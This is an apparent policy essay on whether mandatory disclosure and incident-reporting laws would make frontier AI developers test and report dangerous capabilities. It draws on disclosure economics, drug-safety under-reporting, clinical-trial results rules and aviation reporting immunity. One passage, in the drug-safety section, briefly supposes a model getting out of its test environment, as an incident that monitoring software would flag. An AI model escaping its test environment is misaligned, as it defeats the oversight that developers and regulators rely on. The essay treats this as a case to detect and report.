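The case for mandatory disclosure is probably stronger for AI than for consumer goods. Firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary, but the public learns only the good results from those extra tests, and a government needs the bad ones if a model can help someone make a weapon. An undisclosed result could still protect people if it leads the developer to add safeguards. The economic model leaves out this possibility because its firms can only disclose a bad result or hide it.

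#### When enforcement is imperfect

Polinsky and Shavell assumed that firms obey the duty to disclose. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) asked what happens when the state catches only some of the firms that disobey. Their main example is clinical trials. A firm decides whether to pay for a test, which can come out positive, negative or inconclusive. It can't forge a result, but it can hide a negative one and claim to have nothing to report. When the firm publishes nothing, an agency tests the product itself, and if the product is bad, the agency discovers this with probability ρ. The agency also learns whether the firm already knew, and fines it if so. Whistleblowers, lawsuits or journalists could fill the agency's role.

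A firm with a negative result will report it if the fine is at least

(1 − ρ)/ρ × (profit if it hides the result and escapes detection − profit if buyers know the product is bad)

If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine has to be nine times the profit that the firm protects by hiding.

Dahm and colleagues proved that any enforcement makes reports more honest but also reduces how much a firm will spend on testing. In one of their numerical examples, a firm facing no enforcement tests if it thinks the chance that its product is good is between 0.21 and 0.88. With a 2.5% chance of detection and a fine 16 times the highest possible profit, that range narrows to 0.28–0.81. Some of the firms that still test then always report bad results, and the rest sometimes do.

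The prospect of a fine reduces testing because it makes a bad result more expensive. The agency's inspections also reduce testing, because when the agency finds nothing wrong with an untested product, buyers trust the product more and the firm has less reason to pay for its own test. The European Commission could have the same effect when it uses its power to evaluate AI models. If its evaluators examined a model briefly and found nothing wrong, the developer could cite their conclusion and skip its own, more thorough test.

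Inspections can make hiding more attractive, because a firm that hides a bad result gains buyers' trust if an inspection fails to find it. In one example, the fine needed to deter hiding rises as the chance of detection increases from about 46% to 88%. Dahm and colleagues conclude that a government may do best to tolerate some hiding, even if stricter monitoring would cost it nothing.

These results give the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the numbers put into the model. Only studies of real disclosure laws can show how much companies changed their testing.

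### A worked example with an AI developer

In an invented example, a developer thinks its new model is safe with probability 0.8. It will earn 100 if a test shows the model is safe, 20 if a test shows it is dangerous, and 90 if nobody tests it. The test is free and always accurate.

If the state perfectly enforces the duty to report, a developer that tests can expect to earn 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. Without the test, it earns 90. Testing lowers its expected earnings by 6, so the developer doesn't run the test, even though it's free.

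If the developer can safely hide a bad result, it still earns 90 after getting one, the same as if it had not tested. The test is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 − 90 = 8, so the developer runs it and publishes the result only if it is good.

Now suppose that hiding a bad result carries an expected fine *f*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The developer pays it only if the result is bad, so the test is worth 8 − 0.2*f*. The developer therefore stops testing once *f* exceeds 40. But a developer that already had a bad result would keep hiding it until *f* reached 70, the difference between 90 and 20.

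In this example, therefore, a fine of any size fails to make the developer report bad results. If the fine is below 40, the developer tests and hides bad results. If the fine is above 40, the developer doesn't test, so the public no longer sees even the good results.

If an untested model earns 50, the test is worth 84 − 50 = +34 under perfect enforcement, so the developer now runs it. An expected fine of 30 is enough to make the developer report the result.

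| Expected fine for hiding | Value of the test if an untested model earns 90 | What the developer does | Value of the test if an untested model earns 50 | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | Tests, hides a bad result | +40 | Tests, hides a bad result |
| 20 | +4 | Tests, hides a bad result | +36 | Tests, hides a bad result |
| 35 | +1 | Tests, hides a bad result | +34 | Tests, reports everything |
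| 50 | −2 | Does not test | +34 | Tests, reports everything |
| 80 | −6 | Does not test | +34 | Tests, reports everything |

Under perfect enforcement, a developer will test only if an untested model would earn less than 84, the developer's average earnings when the truth always comes out. Dahm and colleagues assume that an untested product earns less than this average, and they call that the best case for enforcement. If it earns more, say 90, no fine can make a firm both test and report honestly. Polinsky and Shavell don't need the assumption, because firms in their model can change their prices after a test and so always gain something from testing.

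American developers may well be closer to 90 than to 50, because the state laws require no specific test. The EU requires evaluation, so an untested model should be worth less to its developer there.

The example also assumes that readers always interpret silence the same way. Suppose there is no fine and readers begin to suspect silent developers of hiding bad results, so that a silent developer earns only 70. The test is then worth 0.8 × (100 − 70) = +24. If readers become certain that every developer has tested, they will take silence to mean a dangerous result, and a silent developer will earn 20. The test is then worth 0.8 × (100 − 20) = +64, and the developer publishes every result because hiding a bad one gains nothing.

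Perfect enforcement removes the grounds for this suspicion because readers know that a silent developer has no test results to hide. An untested model therefore earns 90 again, and the free test is again worth −6. Matthews and Postlewaite found this paradox. How much it matters in practice depends on how suspicious readers would be without the law, and laboratory evidence suggests that many would be too trusting.

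### Remedies that the models imply

**A duty to test.** Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could control testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. The developer in the example would have to run the test that is worth −6 to it, and the public would learn the result. A company required to test would also lose the excuse that it never ran the test.

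The difficulty is specifying the test. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous. A law that required a 100-question biology test would leave similar gaps if it didn't also specify how testers should elicit the model's abilities. Golding adds that compulsory testing encourages firms to improve their products, but the tests can cost more than the improvement is worth.

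**Worse treatment for untested models.** In the example, a free test becomes worthwhile once an untested model earns less than 84. A law could achieve this by treating a model as dangerous until a test shows otherwise. An untested model would then earn 20, and the test would be worth +64 even under perfect enforcement. OpenAI applied a similar rule to itself when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026. But a small developer with a harmless model would have to pay for tests or accept restrictions that its model doesn't need. A law would have to exempt weak models, and somebody would have to decide which models are weak before anyone had tested them.

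Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, so a bad test result doesn't reduce sales. A duty to disclose therefore makes no difference and can't discourage testing. The firm still wants to know how harmful its product is, because it pays for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care pays nothing, so buyers bear the harm and a bad result puts them off.

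Strict liability has a limit for AI, because the disasters that these laws are meant to prevent could cost more than any developer owns. A company that would go bankrupt after the first $100 billion of damage has no financial reason to prevent the next $100 billion, and so has less reason to test for the worst outcomes.

**Fines that depend on how hard the firm looked.** Strict liability has another problem if looking for harm makes a firm easier to catch. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that check their own compliance with pollution laws. Coors, for example, reviewed its Colorado brewery at considerable expense and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed, although it would never have known of the violations without the company's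 review.

Suppose that the authorities catch 30% of harmful firms that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that haven't, because investigations leave documents and potential whistleblowers behind. If the fine is three and a third times the harm, a firm that has investigated expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes, while one that hasn't expects to pay for half. Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to impose larger fines on firms that haven't investigated, so that both kinds expect to pay for the full harm.

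The authorities usually can't observe how hard a firm looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes. One is how the violation came to light. Suppose that a revealing internal document exposes 70% of the caught firms that had investigated themselves, but only 20% of the caught firms that hadn't. The authorities could then set a fine of one and a third times the harm for cases with such a document and eight times the harm for cases without one, and both kinds of firm would expect to pay for the full harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own percentages require one and a third.) If this rule applied to AI, an internal memo recording an alarming test result would reduce the developer's fine, whereas today it would be the prosecutor's best evidence.

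The firm's own disclosure is another substitute. A firm pays the exact cost of a harm it reports, and more than that if the authorities find a harm it didn't report. The immunity in the draft AI Incident Reporting Act resembles this lower charge for firms that report, but the draft has no extra charge for a developer that never looked for harms. Pfaff and Sanchirico also warn that firms may report their moderate harms to draw attention away from the serious ones.

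The last substitute is called inverse negligence, an extra fine for harms that the firm would have prevented if it had known about them. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, a court would ask whether a competent test would have led the developer to install a filter. If so, the developer would pay the extra fine. Ordinary criminal enforcement instead punishes a company more severely if it knew of the danger.

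All three schemes need large fines and good statistics. A fine of eight times the harm would far exceed the $1 million per violation that California allows. Regulators would also have to know how much more often they catch companies that test than companies that don't. Environmental agencies might learn this from thousands of factories, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their serious incidents are rare.

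### How well the models fit AI developers

The firms in these models test only to influence buyers or set prices, but AI developers also test to improve their products. In the worked example, the free test is worth running under perfect enforcement if it saves the developer more than 6 in engineering costs. Tests of hacking skill probably exceed this threshold easily. Tests of a model's ability to help with pathogens may not, although a developer may need them to decide which questions its filters should block.

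Developers also know something about a model before they test it for dangerous capabilities, such as how it scored on general science questions during training. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when firms have private hunches about their products, buyers should take a decision not to test as a bad sign, since firms with worrying hunches are the most likely to avoid testing. If readers of AI reports reason this way, a developer earns less from an untested model than from an average one, and so has less incentive to skip the tests.

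Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out what a firm knows, because it can demand documents and compel people to testify under oath. This assumption seems realistic for an AI company, where a large biology exercise may involve dozens of employees, contractors and outside specialists, any of whom could talk. The expected fine for hiding a result may therefore be high even if the authorities rarely inspect anyone. In the worked example, though, a high expected fine stops the developer from testing when an untested model earns 90.

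People can also notice when a developer skips a test, because employees know which tests the previous model went through and anyone can compare its system card with the new one. Silence is therefore less ambiguous than in Golding's market, where nobody can check a seller's claim that it has no result. A developer will find it easier to test weakly than to omit a test it has run before, but most of these economic models can't represent a weak test because they treat a test as something a firm either runs or doesn't.

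*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who can choose what kind of test to run. It finds that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that an authority could raise the standard for a pass to give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests. AI developers' capability thresholds are similar to pass/fail tests, with each company setting its own standard. The finding about raising standards is therefore an argument for minimum standards set from outside, like those the FRONTIER Act would introduce.

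The largest mismatch between the theory and AI is in who gets hurt. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a harmful product hurts the people who buy it, so they pay less once they learn of the danger. A company that uses an AI model to write software loses nothing directly if the same model can help a stranger make a pathogen, so it may be willing to pay just as much after the developer publishes an alarming biology result. An alarming cyber result might even attract customers, because a model that can break into a browser is probably also very good at finding bugs. Dahm and colleagues note that a seller has no reason to hide negative results unless disclosing them would reduce its profits.

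Ordinary customers therefore put little pressure on a developer to publish or hide its results. This weakens unravelling, which depends on buyers penalising sellers that don't disclose, and makes voluntary disclosure less reliable than it would be for cars or medicines. It also means that a bad result hurts a developer mainly through regulators, public opinion and the company's own framework. Lawmakers partly determine both the penalty for a bad result and the treatment of untested models. If a law penalises bad results but leaves untested models alone, these economic models predict that testing will fall.

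## Drug safety: how much goes unreported under a legal duty

Economic models of disclosure usually assume that firms obey the law, or that a large enough fine will make them. Drug safety shows how well people obey in practice. Doctors, hospitals and drug companies in many countries must by law report harmful side effects (adverse drug reactions), and researchers have often checked the reports against medical records. Since 2007 the United States has also required companies to publish the results of their clinical trials, which is closer to what the frontier AI laws require of developers.

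### Counting what nobody reported

To measure under-reporting, researchers search for side effects much more thoroughly than in ordinary care, for example by reading the file of every patient on a ward, and then check how many were reported to the regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which researchers counted 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, across Canada over six years. The national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of them.

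Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. Regulators therefore typically received between 2% and 18% of the reactions, a ninefold range. That spread makes the median a poor guide to any particular hospital, let alone to an AI company, but low reporting is not limited to one country or one way of counting.

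Even serious reactions mostly go unreported. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate across five studies was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the rate for serious reactions was 95%. Nineteen studies looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, which should be the easiest kind to recognise, and their median under-reporting rate was 85%.

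The median covers both voluntary and compulsory systems, so it can't show how much a legal duty adds. Measuring that requires comparing countries with different rules, or the same hospitals before and after a change in the law.

### With and without a duty

Health workers must report side effects in the other Nordic countries, but in Finland reporting is voluntary. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022) put under-reporting in the other Nordic countries at 75% to 99%, based on studies from the past 30 years. In their survey of 132 pharmacists, doctors and nurses in Finland, 38% admitted they had not always reported suspected reactions.

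The 38% in Finland and the 75% or more elsewhere are not directly comparable, because the Nordic rates are shares of reactions and the Finnish figure is a share of people, who can acknowledge only the reactions they noticed. Of the 55 respondents who had never filed a report, 43 said they would have reported any reaction they came across. The researchers found it hard to believe that such experienced staff had never seen one.

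The survey is more useful as a measure of how well respondents knew the law. Some 40% wrongly believed that they had to report, and another 21% believed this only for vaccines or for medicines under additional monitoring. Only 17% knew that reporting was voluntary. If most Finnish health workers already think they have some duty to report, a real legal duty might not change their behaviour much.

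In *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, Rydberg, Holm and colleagues (2016) reviewed the records of 706 patients admitted to a Stockholm emergency ward in 2008 and 2009. Sweden then required health workers to report serious reactions, reactions missing from the drug's official description, most reactions to new drugs, and any that seemed to be getting more common. Under these rules, 146 patients had at least one reaction that somebody should have reported, but the regulator had received two reports.

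The same records suggest at what stage reporting failed. Of the 284 patients with any possible reaction, only 16 had a drug-related diagnosis in their discharge letter. Most of the failures probably happened before anyone considered filing a report, because the doctors treated the bleeding or low blood pressure without recording that a drug had caused it. The cause was also often uncertain. Even the reviewers, who had time to study each file, rated 69% of the reactions as no more than "possible" effects of the drug.

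Canada allows a comparison over time. Since 16 December 2019, hospitals have had 30 days to report any serious adverse drug reaction, according to Health Canada's *Serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents reported by Canadian hospitals*. Canadians call the law behind this duty Vanessa's Law, after Vanessa Young, who died in 2000 at the age of 15 from a heart arrhythmia linked to a drug. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* gives the number of reports that hospitals sent in each year:

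| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reports of serious reactions | 723 | 716 | 850 | 4,970 | 4,573 | 3,884 |

Reports rose nearly sixfold in the first year. The legal duty is by far the most likely cause, because the pandemic began a few weeks after the law took effect and probably reduced reporting. Over the next two years, reports fell by 22%. Officials tried to prevent this with webinars, newsletters and, by August 2023, 348 regional outreach activities, but reports never rose again.

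Some hospitals complied with the duty far more than others. Between 2020 and 2022, the five hospitals of the CHU de Québec sent 1,713 reports, while the four hospitals of Toronto's University Health Network sent 38. Differences in size or patients are unlikely to explain this 45-fold gap.

These counts don't show how many reactions hospitals still fail to report. In *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 500 randomly chosen patient records from a heart and lung hospital in Quebec City, 125 for each year from 2018 to 2021. They found 302 serious events but no sign that the hospital had reported any of them to Health Canada, before or after the law.

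The finding of zero reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study was too small to detect even a large improvement. The hospital's own register held 76 reports for the two years after the law took effect, when the hospital had about 32,000 admissions. At that rate, a sample of 250 patients would contain an average of 0.6 reports.

The register does allow a rough estimate. The 250 patients from 2020 and 2021 had 162 serious events. At that rate, 32,000 admissions would produce about 20,700 events, and the 76 reports would cover 0.4% of them. The researchers didn't try to prove that a drug was responsible, so many of these events were probably due to the patient's illness. But even if drugs caused only one event in ten, the hospital reported fewer than 4% of the reactions it should have.

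This hospital had tried to comply. *Impact of Vanessa's Law on the Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (Blonde Guefack Djiokeng, Todkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 260 of the same patients and notes that the hospital trained its staff before the law took effect. The hospital also set up a procedure that used a special form and involved the pharmacy and the records department.

The wording of the duty may be part of the problem. Under Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019), a hospital must provide the information "in their control" about a serious reaction. If no doctor has connected a patient's bleeding with a drug, the hospital arguably has no such information to provide. California's rule on the internal use of AI models has the same weakness when a developer makes no assessment.

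It is also unclear how much the extra reports helped patients. Canada's drug programme makes about 15 safety recommendations a year, and according to the Government of Canada, hospital reports were the main source of only 0.5% of them.

### Why staff don't report, and how long training helps

Most of the reasons health workers give for not reporting adverse drug reactions are mundane. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. In 56 of them, staff didn't know which reactions to report or how to report them. In 55, they lacked the time or the interest, or forgot. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 19 studies, where on average about 20% of respondents named it. In 12 studies, some staff thought reporting wasn't their responsibility.

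In the Finnish survey, two-thirds of those who admitted to not reporting said the reaction was already known. This is a reasonable excuse for one pharmacist, but if everyone reasons this way, the regulator can't work out how common the reaction is. Seven of the nine doctors who answered the question cited lack of time, which was the main reason among doctors.

A frontier AI developer has fewer excuses than a hospital for failing to report. A company with revenue above $500 million can pay staff to read the statute and fill in the forms, and it should have far fewer incidents to report than a hospital has side effects. But those staff depend on colleagues to tell them about incidents. The first person to see one may be an engineer who notices something odd in a log, has other work to finish and isn't sure the model was at fault. The hospital evidence gives reason to worry about this step in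 particular. The engineer may also fear blame, and a promise of immunity could ease that fear.

Training can greatly increase reporting, at least for a while. Kronenfeld, Gamsu and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance*, summarise a randomised trial in which doctors attended a one-hour session and received a reminder card and a report form. Their reports rose from 7.6 to 100.2 per 1,000 physician-years, or about one report per doctor every ten years, while the control group's rose from 11.3 to 14.5. The effect was largest in the first four months and then shrank, but remained statistically significant after a year.

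Easier access to forms seems to do little by itself. In another study that Kronenfeld and colleagues describe, every patient's chart contained a yellow reporting card, and doctors got regular reminders to use it. Reports increased about fivefold over three months. When the spoken reminders stopped, reporting fell quickly, even though the cards were still in the charts.

Kronenfeld and colleagues ran a reporting campaign on the children's wards of an Israeli hospital, where the law obliges doctors to report severe drug reactions. Staff had filed no reports in the previous year. They filed 46 during three months of lectures, posters, weekly text messages and humorous emails, 20 in the next six months, and none in the six months after that. The study had no control group, but chance is unlikely to explain both the rise from zero and the return to it. Only five of the 66 reports concerned serious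 reactions, so the law may not have required most of them.

One alternative is to build reporting into the software that staff already use. A Canadian system called ActionADE lets clinicians record harmful drug reactions for a patient's other carers, and can automatically send the serious ones to Health Canada. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* explains that earlier work in other countries suggested that legal mandates and education campaigns would have limited success. An AI developer's monitoring software could similarly open an incident file whenever a model gets out of its test environment, so that staff would not have to remember to start the process. Someone would still have to decide whether the incident met the legal definition.

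### What manufacturers report

Most reports of side effects come from drug companies. In Canada, industry submitted 96.1% of the reports of serious reactions in 2019, according to the Government of Canada. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* reports that 93.6% of the 96,559 domestic reports that year came from those with a legal duty to report, and that hospitals had that duty only for the last two weeks of December. A company with a safety department evidently files reports far more reliably than a ward doctor. But these figures don't show what share of reactions companies report, since a company hears about most reactions only if a doctor or patient contacts it.

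Drug companies resemble AI developers more than doctors do, because they earn money from the product and a bad report can reduce sales. Their recorded failures are also harder to excuse than a doctor forgetting to report. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, cites several cases in which companies were late to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on deaths in their trials, which made the drugs look safer than they were.

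Lexchin also describes reports that reached the regulator but obscured the danger. The weight-loss drug dexfenfluramine was known to cause high blood pressure in the lungs, but damage to the heart valves was a new and significant problem. Many of the manufacturer's reports listed the lung condition first and the valve damage second, possibly to play down the discovery. Even if such a report contains every relevant fact, an official skimming hundreds of reports may mistake it for another case of the known condition. Evidence of this sort tends to come out through lawsuits and investigative books, so it shows what some companies have done but gives little indication of how often they do it.

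Many reports also contain too little detail to be useful. In a Brazilian study that Aung and colleagues cite, only 4.4% of 999 reports contained enough information to judge whether the drug had caused the reaction. In a Japanese study that used different criteria, 75.6% of more than 8,000 reports were rated as well documented. California's incident reports could easily end up nearer the Brazilian figure, because the statute requires so little detail.

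### Clinical trials: a duty to publish one's own test results

A clinical trial is the closest parallel to a dangerous-capability test, because the company itself produces the evidence. The best-known example of what can go wrong is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck took off the market in 2004, after 80 million patients had used it. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, recounts that Merck's trials had shown an increased risk of heart attacks years before the withdrawal. Merck held the findings back because it worried about comparisons with Pfizer's rival drug, Celebrex.

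Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). The sponsor of a trial, which may be a company, a university or a public body, must register the trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, when it begins. The entry states the trial's purpose and design and which patients can take part. The sponsor must post the results there in a standard format within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Small early trials, called Phase I, are exempt, and a sponsor seeking approval for a new use of a drug can get up to two more years to post results. Regulators issued a final rule in 2016 that sets out the requirements in detail, and it took effect in January 2017.

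Because trials are registered, anyone can measure compliance by counting the ended trials that have no results. The AI laws have no equivalent of this registration. Outsiders may notice when a developer drops an old test, but not when it starts a new one and never mentions it. If developers had to register each dangerous-capability test before running it, an official could see which tests lacked results and ask for them.

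Early compliance with FDAAA was poor. Kao cites a study of 5,600 trials in which only 22% had posted results two years after they ended. In a later study of 13,000 trials, 38% had reported by September 2013. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* cites a 2020 investigation in the journal *Science* of 4,700 trials, of which fewer than half had reported results on time and 31.6% had reported none. These studies selected their trials differently, so compliance may have improved less than the figures suggest.

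Even so, about two-thirds of the trials in the *Science* investigation eventually had results reported, compared with about 6% of side effects in the median study. This is probably because a sponsor always knows which trials it has run, while a doctor has to notice a side effect before reporting it. AI developers also know which tests they have run, so a third of results going unreported is probably a better starting guess for them than 94%, although the one-third figure comes from a system in which everyone can see which results are missing.

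Under FDAAA, the government can fine violators $10,000 a day and withhold research grants. The FDA sent its first notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By the time of the UCLA article, apparently in late 2022, it had sent four notices among nearly 15,000 sponsors. It had collected no fines, though a University of Oxford team that tracks overdue trials calculated that it could have imposed at least $37.43 billion.

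The deterrent was therefore tiny. A year's delay could in theory cost a sponsor $3.65 million. But if half of the 15,000 sponsors had broken the rule, and all four that received a notice had paid for a full year, the average offender would have paid about $2,000. In Dahm and colleagues' model, firms hide bad results when the authorities are unlikely to find out. Here the authorities could see the violations on a public website and still did almost nothing, so a high chance of detection doesn't deter firms unless a penalty follows.

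Lawsuits have cost companies more. In February 2021 a trial court in Hawaii ordered Bristol Myers Squibb and Sanofi to pay $834 million for failing to disclose that their drug Plavix worked less well in many patients of Asian or Pacific Island descent. According to a passage Kao quotes, the companies "deliberately turned a blind eye" because they feared losing sales. The state sued under its consumer protection law, and FDAAA played no part in the penalty.

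### Why competition makes companies report less

Kao studied whether companies report less when they have more competition. The data cover trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. They consist of 147,413 pairs of a trial and a disease, so a trial of a drug for two cancers counts twice. About 20% of the pairs had results within a year and about 30% within two years. The law didn't require results that quickly from every trial, so these figures are not compliance rates.

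Crowded markets could differ from quiet ones in many ways, so Kao looked at what happened after the FDA approved an important new drug from a rival, an event whose exact date companies can't predict. Kao used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reporting for diseases where a rival had just won approval with the change for diseases where none had yet. An approval reduced the chance that a company reported within two years by about 5 percentage points from a base of 41%, a 13% drop. Reporting had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which makes it more likely that the approval caused the drop.

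Reporting fell by a similar amount for drugs that went on to the next stage of development and for drugs that were dropped, so the companies weren't only hiding failures. Kao's explanation is that any result can help competitors, who learn from a failed trial what to avoid and from a successful one where to invest. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, for example, Pfizer stopped existing trials of Celebrex and turned to studying its safety, which it could have done sooner if Merck had published. Publishing early can also weaken a later patent.

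A drug company that publishes nothing may have a very good result that it wants to keep from its competitors. Doctors and investors therefore can't safely assume the worst, as Grossman's apple buyers do when they assume that a silent seller's box is empty. An AI developer might similarly keep quiet about a test to protect elicitation methods that took months to develop. The effect may be weaker in AI, since a score on a biology test gives a rival much less to copy than a drug trial does. But frontier developers compete at least as closely as the companies in Kao's study, and they release new models every few months.

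After a rival's approval, companies were also about 1.6% less likely to randomise patients between treatments. The change is small, but it suggests that a company under competitive pressure may run less informative tests as well as publish fewer of them.

### What the duty achieved by itself

Hardly anyone has enforced these duties. Lavallée and colleagues know of no country that has enforced mandatory reporting of side effects, and the FDA had not collected any fines for missing trial results. The evidence from drug safety therefore shows how people respond to a legal duty to report that is largely unenforced.

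Some organisations do comply with a legal duty to report. Canadian hospitals sent in thousands of reports that they probably would not have sent otherwise, and many trial sponsors post results without a regulator pressing them to. Institutions seem to respond best when they already have the information and employ someone to pass it on. A duty may add very little on a busy ward, where a doctor first has to recognise the drug reaction.

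Frontier AI developers should be easier to supervise than either group. The FDA would have to pursue thousands of sponsors, whereas an official in California or New York could telephone every large developer in an afternoon. Incidents at these companies are also rare enough for an official to follow up each one. Knowing what to ask for is harder, because AI developers don't have to register their tests in advance. The Oxford team could add up $37.43 billion in possible fines only because sponsors had registered their trials beforehand.

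## Aviation: how penalties and immunity change what is reported

Doctors who don't report a side effect are mostly busy or unsure of the cause. In aviation, by contrast, the person who knows most about a near miss is often the pilot or controller who made the mistake, and who can lose their licence by reporting it honestly. Aviation authorities have therefore promised not to punish people who report, and have sometimes withdrawn or narrowed that promise. These changes give some idea of how much reporting depends on fear of punishment, although the number of reports is usually hard to interpret.

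### Compulsory and protected reports

Aviation has compulsory reports of listed events and voluntary reports that carry legal protection. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 covers both. According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, people must report any occurrence that endangers an aircraft or a person, or would if left uncorrected, and they may report other safety matters. A separate 2015 regulation lists the occurrences that must be reported. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, and people who design and build aircraft have 72 hours to report them, as AI developers will have in New York.

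In the United States, an aircraft's operator, usually an airline, must report accidents and listed serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The list includes some of the collision-avoidance alarms that direct pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Voluntary reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

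| | EU Regulation 376/2014 | US reports to the NTSB | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, designers and others | The aircraft's operator | Anyone |
| What they report | Listed occurrences; other concerns if they wish | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Any safety problem except accidents and crimes |
| Who receives it | Usually the employer, which informs the authority | NTSB | NASA, which can't punish anyone |
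| Protection | Against punishment for honest mistakes, but not for gross misconduct | No immunity | Names removed; no fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, on conditions |

### What happens to a report at NASA

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form that has the pilot's name on a detachable strip. Reynard, writing as the system's director, describes what happens next in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. A lawyer with a background in aviation reads the report. NASA sends it to the Justice Department if it describes a crime, or to the NTSB if it describes an accident. In both cases, NASA leaves the name attached and tells the person who filed the report.

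All other reports go to analysts who are experts in flying or air traffic control. If something is unclear, an analyst telephones the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of the reporters they tried to contact (Eisenbraun 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The analyst then removes the strip, posts it back with a date stamp, and deletes the names of people, companies and aircraft from the text. NASA's goal at the time was to do this within 72 hours, and it destroyed the original form after 45 days. By 1980 it had handled more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

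The returned strip matters because the FAA may learn of the same mistake from another source. Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity prevents the FAA from basing a case on the report or on anything derived from it. Transactional immunity protects the pilot from penalties even when the FAA has other evidence. If radar shows that the pilot was 600 feet too high, the FAA can still find a violation, but a pilot who produces the stamped strip pays no fine and keeps flying.

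This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. An airline captain who deliberately skipped a safety check, for example, would not be protected. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

People send reports to NASA for different reasons. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes some reports as terse summaries that pilots seem to have sent only to protect themselves. Other pilots explain in detail how a violation could have ended in a crash, and some report dangers that involved no violation, though they gain nothing by doing so. Immunity therefore brings in some reports of little value, but it can't be the only reason people file.

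Reynard considers use immunity essential, but can imagine a successful system that starts without transactional immunity. The draft AI Incident Reporting Act comes close to offering use immunity alone. Experience in aviation gives this design some support, but one difference is that the developer would report directly to the government.

### Near misses from 1968 to 1971

In the 1960s the FAA had information that many pilots kept quiet about near misses because they feared enforcement. From 1 January 1968 it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near miss that somebody reported. Under the terms in the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), the promise covered pilots, controllers and anyone else involved, ruled out even remedial measures, and applied even if an investigation later revealed a violation. On written request, the FAA would also keep the report and the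 names from the public. The FAA had planned a one-year study but extended the policy to the end of 1971.

The FAA then let the immunity lapse. According to the agency's chronology, reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA saw no need to continue because later data had confirmed the findings of its 1969 study. Eisenbraun writes that reporting then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the programme.

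The details are too weak for that to be strong evidence for immunity. Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on 1979 testimony by the president of a business aviation association, who was trying to save a later immunity scheme. According to the account, the FAA revoked immunity after about a year, but the agency's own circulars show that it lasted four. Pilots also lost the postage-free reporting form along with immunity, when the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) cancelled it. They may have reported less because they feared penalties again, because reporting had become more trouble, or because the FAA no longer seemed very interested.

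The reports gave a distorted picture of where collisions happened. Most of the hazardous near misses in the FAA's study occurred in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The NTSB found that most of the 38 midair collisions that same year happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. Immunity can't produce reports of near misses that nobody noticed, and a pilot at a small airfield without a controller may not notice one.

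### The same promise from a different recipient

In May 1975 the FAA tried again with a broader programme for all kinds of hazards. It offered immunity from discipline except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted an outside body to handle the reports, and most other aviation organisations also opposed the scheme. Many of their members believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from its earlier near-miss study, and few people submitted reports to the new programme.

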